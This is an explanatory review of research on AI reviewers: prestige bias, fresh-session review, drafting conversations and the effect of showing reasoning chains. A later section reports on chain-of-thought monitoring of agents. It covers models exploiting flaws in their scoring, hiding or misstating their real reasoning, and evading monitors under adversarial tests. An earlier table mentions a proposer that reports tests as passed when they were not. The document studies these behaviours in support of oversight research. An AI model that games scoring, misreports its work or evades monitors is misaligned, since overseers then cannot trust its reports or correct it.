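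Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared the scores AI reviewers gave each paper when it was listed under eight strong and eight weaker universities. The whole-number scores usually tied. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, gave accepted papers the same score in 97% of comparisons. When the scores differed, the paper usually scored higher under the stronger university. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, it scored higher under the stronger university in 25% of comparisons and lower in 7%.

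A tie in the printed scores can hide a preference, because a model that prints "6" may have given some probability to 5 and some to 7. Macharla Vasu and colleagues used those probabilities to calculate a finer score, on which the stronger university won 57% of Llama's comparisons and lost 28%. A win by 0.01 counts as much as a win by a full point, so these percentages show which university a model favored more often, but not by how much. They matter most to a developer who uses the finer scores, for instance to rank drafts.

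Some of the reviews mentioned the university. One included the comment "The authors are from CMU [Carnegie Mellon], so that's a good sign." Others didn't mention it, but it may still have affected them.

Zhao and colleagues used much newer models as reviewers. For each paper, the model either saw no author or read that the author was little known, mid-career, or a well-known senior researcher "with over 100,000 citations". Moving from the lowest description to the highest raised the average rating by 0.2 to 0.6 points in four of the five models, all but GPT-5.6 Sol. Ratings went up in steps of 2, so an average rise of 0.5 would result if one paper in four moved up a step. Their paper gives the average rise across all five models as 0.32 in one place and 0.18 in another, for what seems to be the same setup. Blind scores fell between the extremes, so revealing an author's standing helped well-known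 authors and hurt little-known ones. The gap remained when the models saw the main body of the paper and not just the abstract and introduction.

Naming an author's institution barely changed the scores given by Alharbi's two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. Qwen's average score was 7.43 with no author, 7.44 with a prestigious institution and 7.38 with an obscure one, and Pixtral's scores varied just as little. The institution also made no significant difference to how many planted errors the models found.

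This is weaker evidence of fairness than it seems. When given only the text, both models gave every group of papers an average score of about 7, including papers that human reviewers had given 3.4. If a model's scores hardly change with a paper's quality, they may not change with its author either. The labels were also milder than Zhao and colleagues' because they included an institution but not the author's achievements. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found roughly similar small effects on whole-number scores in some older models, so the two results conflict less than their conclusions do.

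Most other studies also find that rank matters. In *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, Sajeva and Merialdo (2026) found systematic bias when they attached invented CVs or famous names to abstracts. Popov cites Rospocher's *Author metadata affects large language model scores in scientific peer review* (2026) as showing that publication records and institutional standing change AI verdicts. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), revealing authors' identities made an AI reviewer about 25% less likely to recommend rejection. Authors from less prestigious institutions faced more rejections even though their papers received nearly the same quality scores. Huber and colleagues, by contrast, found that human reviewers' assessment of the evidence itself changed with the name. If an AI reviewer's scores are steadier than its recommendations, that is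 another reason to let software apply the cut-off.

Alharbi also varied whether the models saw the papers' figures. Adding the figures raised Qwen's scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points and Pixtral's by 0.1 to 0.2, but both models found fewer of the planted errors. Qwen's detection rate fell from 11% to 6%, and Pixtral's fell from 18% to 14%. Some of the errors were false descriptions of a figure, which a reviewer can catch only by looking at the figure, and neither model did this reliably. Half of the reviews written without figures described figures anyway. A developer who adds an input to help a reviewer catch certain errors should therefore check that the reviewer can use it.

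### What the reviewer could do with the truth

Some facts about the proposer may still be worth telling the reviewer, such as a tendency to invent citations. A reviewer who knows that the proposer is an older model, trained before a programming library's functions changed, can look for calls that no longer work. The reviewer may also need to know whether an agent has permission to delete anything before judging its plan to delete a folder.

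None of the experiments described here shows that knowing who wrote a work makes an AI reviewer more accurate, and most could not have shown it. Zhao and colleagues gave every paper all three reputations, and Popov put all six filenames on every document, so the labels carried no information about which work was better. These designs can measure the harm a label does, but not the benefit it might have if it were informative.

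Alharbi's study comes closest to showing a gain, though it didn't tell the models who wrote the work. An instruction to check the abstract's numbers against the results, and claims about figures against the figures, raised the share of planted errors that the models found from 12.1% to 22.2%. The instruction described much the same kinds of error that Alharbi had planted, just as a developer's instruction based on a log of a model's past mistakes would describe the kinds of error that model tends to make. The models still missed 78% of the errors, and the detection rate doesn't measure how many unfounded complaints the instruction added.

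Naming the proposer is also a poor way to tell a reviewer how that model tends to fail. The reviewer can use the name for this only if it already knows the model's failure patterns, and a reviewer trained before the model's release can't have learned them in training. The developer has the logs and can describe the patterns directly.

| What the developer knows about the proposer | What the reviewer could receive |
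|---|---|
| It invents citations | An instruction to open each source and confirm that it supports the claim |
| It reports tests as passed when they were not | The output of the tests |
| Its training predates a change in a library | The current documentation, and an instruction to check each call against it |
| It may read the payroll records but not change them | A list of permitted actions, or an automatic check |
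| It comes from the same model family as the reviewer | Nothing; the developer could assign a different reviewer |

These alternatives also need testing. The instruction should describe the check without accusing the author. A reviewer can act on "open each source", but "this author is careless" may only make it stricter with everything. If only one model's drafts come with a request to check citations, the request itself labels them. Giving the same instruction for every draft avoids this, though some of the checking will be wasted.

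None of this hides a style that the reviewer may favor. The developer could have another model rewrite each draft in neutral prose, as Chae and colleagues did with the research proposals. But a rewrite can correct a mistake or introduce one, and the reviewer would then be judging different work. For code or a contract, where the exact wording matters, using a reviewer from another model family is safer.

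## Showing the reviewer the conversation that produced the work

Khullar and colleagues found that models rate their own earlier output more favorably than identical output attributed to another model. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) recommends copying the finished work into a new session and reviewing it there. This removes the reviewer's earlier replies, but also everything the user said during drafting, including their decisions.

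In what developers call a fresh session, the reviewer may be the same model that wrote the draft, but it has no record of the drafting and receives only the finished work and whatever the developer adds. Anthropic recommends fresh sessions in its guide to Claude Code, its coding agent, saying that a model in a new session won't be biased toward code it just wrote. It also warns that a model performs worse as its session fills with messages, files and command output, and may start to forget early instructions.

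Song adds anchoring, the pull of early choices on later judgment. For example, if a user and a model agree at the start to store dates as text, their later work builds on that choice, and the model may still assume it when reviewing the result. A new reader is freer to ask why the dates are text. Song also cites an experiment in which 14 models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they came from outside. Song estimates that a drafting session routinely passes 50,000 tokens, while the finished work is about 5,000.

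### Google's elephants and goldfish

Google has built a design workflow around fresh sessions, which its originator, Dave Rensin, describes in *Elephants, Goldfish and the New Golden Age of Software Engineering* (2026). Before anyone writes code, a person and a model discuss an idea and write a design document in a long conversation, called the "elephant." A new session with no memory, called the "goldfish," then reads the document. If the goldfish can't understand the plan from the document alone, the document needs more detail.

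In October 2026 Google released a plugin that automates the process. Thousands of Google employees use it every day, according to *Introducing the Elephant-Goldfish Model plugin* (Google Open Source, 2026). The developer and the elephant first debate the design under a "No Code" rule, then draft a document that covers the problem, the technical plan, the alternatives they considered and the files to change. Goldfish then review the document. One explains the design back to the elephant, several others act as hostile critics and look for edge cases and hidden dependencies, and a final one checks that the document contains every file path, data structure and function signature a programmer would need.

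The announcement argues that goldfish make objective critics because they share no "blind spots" with the designer. That is true of blind spots that come from the conversation, but a goldfish that runs on the same model as the elephant has had the same training and will probably miss many of the same things.

### A fresh session against a second look

Song tested fresh-session review on 30 pieces of work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean. They were code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, and each contained five planted errors, such as a date function that counted Saturdays as business days. The same model reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions.

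| Review | What the reviewer had | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first look | The work and the drafting conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the user's original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second look | The work, the conversation and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

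Recall is the share of planted errors that the review reported. F1 combines it with precision as

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is low if either is low. A reviewer therefore can't score well by flagging everything, or by reporting a single error it is sure of. (Song calculated F1 for each review and then averaged, so the formula doesn't exactly reproduce the last column.) The scores look poor partly because a real error that nobody had planted counted as a false alarm.

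The fresh session clearly beat a second look in the same session, by a margin that would arise by chance about 4 times in 1,000. The second look also had lower precision than the first, which suggests that a model asked to look again mostly adds noise. However, the fresh sessions tended to produce reviews in English, while the same-session reviews were in Korean, and the program that matched reports to planted errors relied partly on Korean keywords. Song can't tell which condition this favored.

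The fresh session came first only in the first of the three runs, where it scored 37.2%; it scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two. The first version of the paper presented its lead over a single same-session review as significant, based on the first run alone, and stated that the ranking held in all three.

Song later found that 92% of the error descriptions in the third same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm that a model had produced them. That run had also scored lowest of the three, at 19.4%. Leaving it out raised the same-session average from 24.5% to 27.1% and cut the fresh session's lead from about 4 points to 1.5. The probability of a lead at least as large as the one observed arising by chance rose from 4% to 26%.

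This matters because most people now get a single review in the same session that produced the work, so most readers would act on how that compares with a single review in a fresh session. The first version gave them a reason to expect that a fresh session would catch more errors. The corrected data don't show that, but they don't show that the two are equal either. The remaining advice is that anyone who wants a second review should get it in a fresh session.

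Khullar and colleagues found clearer harm from reviewing in the same session, but they measured ratings and approvals, whereas Song counted errors in a list. A model that would approve its own code may still list faults in it when asked.

Song's later paper, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), looked at which errors the reviews caught. Of the errors found by either of two fresh Claude reviews, both found 52% on average. The overlap between a fresh review and a same-session one was 60%, so there is no sign that a fresh session by itself makes a model miss different errors. Overlap was lower between different models, at 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4 and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Differences in how many errors each reviewer finds could explain part of that.

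Song's planted errors were wrong facts, contradictions, unsuitable assumptions about the setting, passages a reader could misunderstand, and omissions. None of these types was defined as a departure from the user's request, so the drafting conversation was unlikely to help the reviewer find them.

### A timeout that nobody agreed to

*The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) gives a reviewer the conversation as well as the design document. In one example, a developer asks for pending chat commands to expire after 60 seconds, but the design document specifies five minutes. A fresh reviewer can read the document carefully, explain exactly when a command expires, and still approve a design that contradicts the developer's request. The same document would be correct if the developer had asked for five minutes, so reading it more carefully can't reveal the error.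 A reviewer who also has the conversation can find the error by comparing the two times.

The same document contains two other kinds of defect. It requires event logging but omits the decision to disable disk writes during tests, so a careful reader might wonder how the tests avoid writing to the disk. It also gives the number of events the system emits as ten but lists twelve, an error any reader can find by counting.

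Farrag planted three defects of each kind in each of 47 public design documents. For each document, a separate AI session wrote a drafting conversation of about 2,000 words. The conversation stated every dropped decision and every contradicted requirement once, among seven or eight other agreements that the document respected. Claude Opus then reviewed each document three times with the conversation and three times without it. Every review used a fresh session and the same request, which named the kinds of defect to look for. Farrag also ran Google's plugin on the documents alone.

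| Defect | Reviewer with the conversation | Reviewer with the document only | Google's plugin, document only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The document leaves out an agreed decision | 94.8% | 62.4% | 53.9% |
| The document conflicts with a requirement stated only in the conversation | 98.3% | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| The defect is visible in the document | 87.5% | 88.4% | 79.4% |

Farrag had discarded any conflict that a document-only reader flagged in trials, so that only the conversation could reveal the rest. The 0.2% is therefore a product of the design. The 98.3% is a real result, because the reviewer could have overlooked a requirement that appeared once in 2,000 words.

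Farrag did not filter the omitted decisions in this way, so the 62.4% shows how often a reviewer could notice a gap from these documents alone. Of the 141 omitted decisions, the document-only reviewer noticed 79 in all three runs, 19 in one or two, and 43 in none. Repeating the review would have caught few of the omissions it missed. In the 140 cases where two runs had missed an omission, the third run caught it 11 times, while a reviewer with the conversation caught it 121 times.

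The two reviewers did almost equally well on defects visible in the document, detecting 370 and 374 of 423. After allowing for sampling error and mistakes by the judges, Farrag estimates that reading the conversation could have lowered the detection rate by at most about 4.5 percentage points. So neither anchoring nor the extra text did much harm in this test. Farrag also tried conversations of 10,000 to 11,000 words on 15 of the documents, and the reviewer still found 92% of omitted decisions, 99% of conflicts and 90% of visible defects. Those conversations come to perhaps 15,000 tokens, well short of the 50,000 that Song considers routine.

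Farrag's experiment shows that reading the conversation that produced a design does little harm to a fresh reviewer's judgment. It doesn't show that the session that drafted the design can safely review it, because Farrag's reviewer hadn't drafted anything. The prompt only presented the conversation as the reviewer's own earlier exchange, and Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it wrote something has much less effect than the model actually having written it.

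The conversations were also easier to use than real ones. Their writer stated each agreement explicitly, and nobody changed their mind. In a real session, the developer might ask for 60 seconds, try 90, then go back to 60 after a test fails. The reviewer would have to work out which decision was final, and some decisions might appear only in the output of a command.

Three AI models judged whether each review had reported each defect, and Farrag only briefly reviewed their assessments. One judge was Opus, whose model family had also prepared the materials. The gap on omissions is too large for judging errors to explain easily. But nobody checked the reviewers' other complaints. The document-only reviews averaged 23 findings, of which about 18 matched no planted defect, and some of those may have been genuine problems. Someone deciding how much reading a review will take needs to know how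 many were genuine.

Planted defects may also be easier to find than natural ones. Farrag included 11 older documents that each had a defect the project's developers later corrected. The reviewer with a conversation flagged 3 of these defects, and the document-only reviewer flagged 4. These conversations contained nothing beyond the documents, so they could not have helped the first reviewer. Still, both reviewers did far worse on these defects than on planted defects visible in the text.

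Google's plugin typically took nine minutes per document, compared with less than two for the single document-only reviewer, and found somewhat fewer defects. Under an earlier version of the judging rules, that difference in defects could have been due to chance. Farrag ran the plugin without a person to settle its findings and without access to the project's code, though the workflow allows for both. The test also counted only planted defects, and finding those is only part of a goldfish's purpose.

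### Understanding the design and checking the agreement

One document, from the plugin's own project, proposed support for three coding agents. The goldfish that tested comprehension correctly named all three and described the plan for testing them. It then asked where to find the support table, and the final report included a request for the developer to identify the file. The missing file name was not one of the planted defects, but adding it would save a programmer from having to search for the table.

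A comprehension check like this works only if the reader hasn't seen the conversation. A reader who has seen it can fill a gap in the document without noticing, but a programmer who later receives only the document can't. To check that the document matches what the user decided, the reviewer needs the conversation or some other record of those decisions. The five-minute timeout would pass a comprehension check because the document states it clearly, but it would fail a comparison with what the developer asked for.

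A developer who wants both answers can run two reviews in separate sessions. Farrag also suggests labelling each finding with the material needed to verify it, such as two passages in the document, a decision in the conversation, or a claim in the document and a code file. The developer then knows where to look before changing anything.

Existing tools often don't ensure that the reviewer can do the second check. Farrag examined the documentation of eight tools, seven of which describe a review step. Four of these seven prescribe a fresh session, one lets the reviewer use the drafting discussion, and two don't specify. Only two explicitly list the original requirements among the reviewer's inputs. With the others, a clean report is poor evidence that the design matches what the user wanted, unless the developer has added the requirements.

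### A list of decisions without the argument

The reviewer needs one line of the conversation to check the timeout, so the developer could supply a list of agreed decisions and leave out the discussion that led to them. The reviewer would have less to read and would not see the proposer's case for its own choices. Anthropic's guide describes a similar approach, in which a fresh reviewer sees the changed code and a plan or criteria to check it against, but not the reasoning behind the change. Google's plugin produces a brief of agreed concepts during drafting and can give its reviewers a reading list. Farrag left that list empty, but a developer could put the brief on it.

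No published experiment seems to have compared such a list with the full conversation on the same work. Farrag notes that a shorter record could take less effort to read, but calls its fidelity "an empirical question", especially after requirements change. Other studies are relevant to parts of the idea.

Reviewers can use a written list when its entries are explicit. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) had models compare code from 109 open-source projects with the projects' own records of design decisions. The strongest models were over 90% accurate overall, but they had trouble with decisions about infrastructure, intentions the record only implied, and telling a broken decision from one for which there was no evidence in the code. Reviewers can also be too strict. Jin and Chen (2026) found in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* that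 models checking code against requirements sometimes reject correct code. Anthropic's guide also warns that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work, and advises limiting the reviewer to gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements.

Keeping the list complete may be harder than using it. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) placed 20 project constraints in an 88-turn conversation, each mentioned once in passing. A model summarized the conversation, then summarized its own summary two more times as work continued. After the third round, 53% of the constraints were gone on average, including a client's veto on a particular database and a server location chosen to comply with privacy law. The model went ahead with default choices and gave no sign of uncertainty. Coding agents automatically compress long sessions in a similar way, so a list written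 at the end of a project may be based on a record that has lost half of the decisions.

There is some evidence that leaving out the history helps. In *VETR*, Ma, Ai and colleagues (2026) built a system that edits 3D scenes by rewriting the programs that generate them. One agent proposes changes and keeps a history of its attempts. A second agent, which doesn't see that history, compares the latest picture with a goal image. When Ma and colleagues let the second agent share the first one's memory, errors in the final pictures rose by 12.7% on one measure and 23.7% on another. The goal image serves the same purpose as the decision list, since it shows what the user wants without the argument. But these figures measure errors in the finished pictures, not how many faults the second agent caught, and a goal image is far more complete than a list of decisions is likely to be.

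Showing reviewers the requirements may make their reviews slightly worse when the errors lie within the work. When Song gave fresh reviewers the original request as well as the work, F1 fell by 2.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and hardly changed for GPT-5.4. Song didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance, and the drop for Flash shrinks to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as zero.

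A list written by the drafting model can repeat that model's mistakes. If the model misread 60 seconds as five minutes, a list written from its own understanding will also give five minutes, and the reviewer will find that the design matches the list. A safer list, which the user can check quickly, quotes the user's words from when each decision was made and records when a later decision replaces an earlier one. The reviewer should also know that the list may be incomplete, since judges in the experiment with internet standards trusted an incomplete list over evidence in the texts they were given.

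Farrag has released the planted defects and scripted conversations, so another researcher could add a reviewer who receives only a list. But those conversations state every decision plainly, so a good list is easy to extract. A more demanding test would use conversations in which the user changes their mind.

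## Showing the reviewer the proposer's reasoning

A list of agreed decisions shows a reviewer what the user wanted, but not how the proposer got from those decisions to its answer. Many models now write out their reasoning step by step before answering, and a developer can pass this text, called a chain of thought or reasoning chain, to the reviewer along with the answer.

The same reasoning chain can expose a wrong answer to one reviewer and make it convincing to another. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, give the example of a small model that had to name the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns". The model first placed the song on the wrong album. It then guessed that the girl was a fan who took part in the video, and settled on the name Amanda Kessel. The expected answer was Lisa Stelly. A reviewer who knows the band's albums can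 spot the mistake in the first step and so has a reason to doubt the name. A reviewer who doesn't know them may believe it, because the chain reads like someone gradually remembering.

### Ten judges and 500 answers

Tu and colleagues had this model, Qwen3-8B, answer 500 questions from memory. The questions came from Natural Questions, a collection of factual questions with short answers, and the model got 23.2% right. Ten models then judged every answer twice, once from the question and answer alone and once with the reasoning as well. A judge had to reply "certain" if it was sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" if it wasn't, so a rejection may mean only that the judge had doubts.

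The paper's tables give each kind of mistake as a share of all 500 questions. For example, the Qwen3-8B judge wrongly accepted answers to 38.2% of the questions when it saw no reasoning. Since 76.8% of the answers were wrong, it accepted about half of the wrong ones (38.2/76.8). This report's table converts the figures for five judges the same way.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Correct answers rejected, answer only | Correct answers rejected, with reasoning |
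|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% | 57% | 25% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

All seven weaker judges accepted more wrong answers once they saw the reasoning. Of the three stronger ones, GPT-4o hardly changed, while DeepSeek and Claude became much stricter. Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can partly use reasoning as evidence. Consistent with this, Claude's mistakes fell from 121 to 80 out of 500.

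That improvement depends on how many of the answers were wrong. If half had been correct, and Claude's error rates on right and wrong answers had stayed the same, showing it the reasoning would have raised its mistakes from 19% of answers to 26%. Its d′, the measure of discrimination used earlier, falls from about 1.9 to 1.6, and the other nine judges' d′ falls too. The falls range from 0.1 to 0.7, though with only 116 correct answers the smaller ones could be noise. On these questions, the reasoning made some judges more lenient and others stricter, but there is no sign that it helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

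On easy arithmetic, the same leniency looks like better judgment. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of a set of grade-school problems correctly, and when it judged its own answers with the reasoning shown, its accuracy as a judge rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. But it was accepting 99% of the answers, and accepting all of them would have scored 94%. The harm is clearer on a set of 140 competition problems, half of them answered correctly, where showing the reasoning reduced Qwen3-14B's accuracy as a judge from 80% to 56% and GPT-4o's from 96% to 90%.

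A judge that isn't misled by one model's reasoning may still be misled by another's. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, Claude accepted 12% of the wrong answers without the reasoning and 63% with it. GPT-4o's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 17% to 87%. Claude also rejected more of the correct answers when it saw the reasoning. A developer who tests a reviewer on a weak model's drafts could therefore miss how often it accepts wrong answers when a stronger model supplies the reasoning.

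### What the judges were reacting to

To find out what made a chain convincing, Tu and colleagues took chains from the Natural Questions test and inserted four true sentences irrelevant to the question, such as the statement that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They left the answers unchanged, and 44.8% of them were correct.

The Qwen3-8B judge passed Qwen3-8B's work 91% of the time with its original reasoning, and 61% of the time with the four irrelevant sentences at the start of the chain. The GPT-4o judge's pass rate fell from 49% to 18%, and the DeepSeek judge's from 24% to 1%, so DeepSeek must have rejected nearly every correct answer in the set. Putting the same sentences at the end of the chain lowered the pass rates of Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o less, to 86% and 39%.

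Pass rates usually fell further when some of the inserted sentences were false, but they didn't fall steadily as the number of false sentences rose. GPT-4o accepted 13% of answers when one of the four inserted sentences was false and 23% when the passage contained the most errors.

The judges treated the inserted text as strong evidence against the answer, even though it had no bearing on the answer. A reviewer might still reasonably suspect that a model is malfunctioning if it brings up the solar system while answering a question about pop music. The experiment also doesn't test the most useful thing a reviewer could do with reasoning, which is to find a false step that the answer depends on. Drexler's suggestion that critics should reject poorly explained plans needs some care, because critics may reject sound plans with untidy explanations.

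Tu and colleagues point out that a judge that can't tell whether an answer is right may be no better at checking the reasoning, which gives it several claims to verify instead of one. This is clearest for questions of fact, where the judge has to recall something else to check each step. Arithmetic is different, because a judge may be able to check that 17 × 24 is 408 without being able to solve the problem it appears in. Even a confirmed mistake in the reasoning doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because a model can reach a correct answer through faulty reasoning.

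### Newer judges and plausible explanations

Those judges are now old models, and they had to answer without reasoning first. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on questions about medical images, charts and other pictures. Each judge saw the picture, the question and a proposed answer. Of the 180 answers, 96 were wrong. The researchers then added one of several kinds of explanation without changing the answer.

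Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42% of the wrong answers on average. This fell to 29% when they saw the reasoning the proposer wrote with its answer, and to 30% when they saw a short justification written afterwards. Rejections of correct answers fell by nearly as much, from 23% to 12% with the reasoning and 13% with the justification. On average, the judges' threshold shifted clearly toward acceptance, while d′ hardly changed. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy could miss this shift.

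A judge accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers it had called "definitely incorrect" when they came with a plausible explanation. Adding empty filler instead of an explanation reversed 10% of these verdicts, which suggests roughly how many would have changed anyway.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions, and rejected slightly more wrong answers when they saw explanations. The content of the explanation had little effect on Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts, while Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But Luna also became more lenient on a second set of pictures. Being able to answer the question wasn't enough protection either. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered every question in an easy set correctly, yet persuasive explanations still reduced its rejections of deliberately wrong answers by 6 points.

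Removing persuasive language from an explanation probably wouldn't help much. Cai and colleagues also tried 41 persuasion techniques, which on average worked no better than a plain justification. How persuasive the wording sounded did not correlate with how much it misled the judges. The explanation seems to have misled them because it supported the particular answer they were judging. An explanation taken from another question made every judge stricter.

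Merging the answer and explanation into a single response increased the effect, so a developer who shows both should keep them separate. Telling judges to decide conservatively raised the rejection of wrong answers by about a quarter compared with persuasive explanations alone, and telling them to answer the question themselves first raised it by 13%. Results varied widely between judges, and the conservative instruction did not help with one of them. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict did not remove the effect.

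Moving the cut-off would easily correct a uniform shift in threshold. But some drafts come with long explanations and others with none, so the same cut-off would favor drafts with explanations. If the verdicts also train the proposer, training will favor explanations that win approval. Frankel and Kartik advise giving less weight to this sort of manipulable input.

### When the question is what the agent was trying to do

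So far the judges have had to decide whether an answer was right. When a reviewer has to judge an agent's conduct instead, the agent's reasoning can be the only evidence. Suppose an agent deletes a log file during a task. It may be making room on a full disk or removing the record of its own mistake. A reviewer who sees only the command can't tell which, but the agent's reasoning just before the deletion might reveal the reason.

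Researchers call a reviewer of this kind a monitor, and an agent monitorable to the extent that a monitor can predict relevant facts about its behavior, such as whether it cheated. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In some, researchers changed something in the agent's situation and tested whether the monitor could tell that the change caused the agent to behave differently. In others, the monitor had to identify the steps a model had taken to solve a problem, or say whether a coding agent had exploited a flaw in its scoring.

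In almost every setting, monitors that read a model's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that read only its actions and final outputs. They also improved more when given extra time to think. Models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. One test of whether models reveal that they are trying to please the user was an exception, with very low monitorability.

OpenAI also tried asking agents follow-up questions, such as whether they had done anything "sketchy", and let the monitor read the reasoning behind the reply. This helped more than reading the reply alone, because the models' reasoning included things that their answers left out. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in *looped* models, which pass their internal state through the same layers several times. In some cases, a small model's reasoning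 openly linked its answer to a cue in the prompt, but its final answer omitted the link even though the instructions asked for a brief explanation. An agent's explanation to the user is therefore a poor substitute for its reasoning when a reviewer wants to know why it acted.

Written reasoning can be useful without being complete. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. The monitor can supply that step itself and still follow the calculation. The reasoning only needs to include what the monitor can't supply, in a form it can interpret.

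*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) expresses part of this as a condition. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning and O the final action or answer. For the reasoning to add anything, the quantity

I(Z; O | X)

must be above zero, where I is the measure of shared information introduced earlier. In other words, once the monitor knows the prompt, the reasoning must still tell it something about what the model went on to do. If the model would write the same reasoning whatever it did next, reading it can't help. The paper also separates an ideal monitor, which uses all the information available, from a real one with limited ability. The judges in the trivia test show how wide that gap can be, since an ideal judge would never have done worse for seeing more.

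A model may leave the real grounds for a decision out of its reasoning, or write reasoning that misleads the reader. Reasoning that describes a plan to cheat is therefore much better evidence of cheating than reasoning without such a plan is of honesty, and a monitor should see the model's actions as well.

The advantage of reading the reasoning may also shrink. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they write, both indirect signs that a model may be hard to monitor. Better base models and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase control over what is written. The researchers expect models' reasoning to become harder to monitor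 as the models grow more capable. OpenAI reported in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions. That finding comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade them, and overall Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

### The author's rationale in code review

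Programmers usually submit a code change with a description of what it does and why. The author writes this description for the reviewer, unlike a reasoning chain. It may be the only statement of the change's purpose, and it is also the author's case for approval.

Reviewers say they want more than the proposer's argument for a change when AI wrote the code. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries about reviewing changes by people and by AI. For AI changes, 55.2% said that working through the critical cases themselves was sufficient evidence for approval, compared with 28.5% for human changes. The share who would withhold approval while some uncertainty remained was 43.9% for AI changes and 19.4% for human changes. These are self-reports, and the survey didn't measure whether their reviews caught more defects.

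Rahman and colleagues recommend that review tools separate what the AI has claimed from what a person has validated. They also cite research linking how coding agents describe their changes to whether projects accept them. That link could mean that good descriptions help reviewers understand sound changes, or that they help unsound changes get accepted.

A reviewer can use a description without trusting it, by treating each statement as a claim to test. Suppose an agent changes an online shop's code so that an empty basket no longer causes a crash, and describes the change as follows.

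| Statement in the description | What the reviewer should do with it |
|---|---|
| "An empty basket now gives a total of zero" | Run the code with an empty basket |
| "Nothing else relies on the old behavior" | Search for other code that calls this function |
| "All tests pass" | Run the tests, and check that one of them uses an empty basket |
| "The customer asked for zero instead of an error message" | Find the customer's request |
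| "This is the cleanest solution" | Ignore it, unless the project has a rule about style |

A reviewer who reads the description first may take the second statement for granted. The reviewer then looks at the changed function, finds nothing wrong, and never searches for the invoice program that treats a total of zero as a paid order. If the statement is written as a task instead, the reviewer looks for that program.

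The fourth statement needs a source outside the description, such as the drafting conversation, because an agent that misunderstood the customer will repeat the mistake in its description.

The list also covers only what the author thought to mention. For example, it omits the case of a basket whose only item has been discontinued. A reviewer should therefore also work out some critical cases from the requirements and the code, as many practitioners in the survey say they do.

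### None of it, all of it, or only the claims

The experiments don't compare all three ways of handling reasoning on the same work, but they suggest where each belongs.

| What the reviewer receives | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | The reviewer can check the answer against a source, a calculation or a test | It misses a faulty method that happened to give a correct answer |
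| All the reasoning | The question is about an agent's conduct, or the argument is part of the work | A fluent argument makes it too lenient, or a clumsy one too strict |
| Only checkable claims | The reviewer has the means to check each claim | It doesn't look beyond the claims on the list |

When the reviewer only has to judge whether an answer is correct, leaving out the reasoning is a sensible default. Most of the judges that Cai and colleagues tested became more lenient toward wrong answers when they saw explanations, and they could have checked the answers against the pictures without the explanations. But the reviewer of a mathematical proof has to see every step, because the argument is what readers will rely on. The reviewer of a design document that must justify its choices also needs to see the reasoning.

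Listing only the claims should remove the connected story that makes a wrong answer seem likely, while keeping the details that a reviewer can test. Alharbi's result offers some support, since telling AI reviewers to carry out specific checks nearly doubled the share of planted errors they found in papers. But a claim that points to its evidence can still persuade reviewers to accept a wrong answer. In one of their tests, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object that the proposed answer named, whether or not the answer was right. Judges rejected 57.5% of wrong answers when they saw only a plain explanation, and 50.3% when they also saw the box. Some judges seem to have taken the box, which only showed where the object was, as proof that it was the right object.

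How the developer words the check matters too. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three AI judges rated explanations of why someone's request had been denied. When asked whether the stated reasons were true, the judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. But an explanation whose advice would have worked had only a 56% to 62% chance of outscoring one whose advice would have failed. A true reason can lead to bad advice if a request fails for two reasons and the explanation mentions only one, because fixing that one won't get the request approved. When the judges were asked instead whether changing exactly the facts named would get the request approved, the chance rose to 97% for GPT-6 Luna and 92% for Gemma 4, but only 67% for Qwen3.8.

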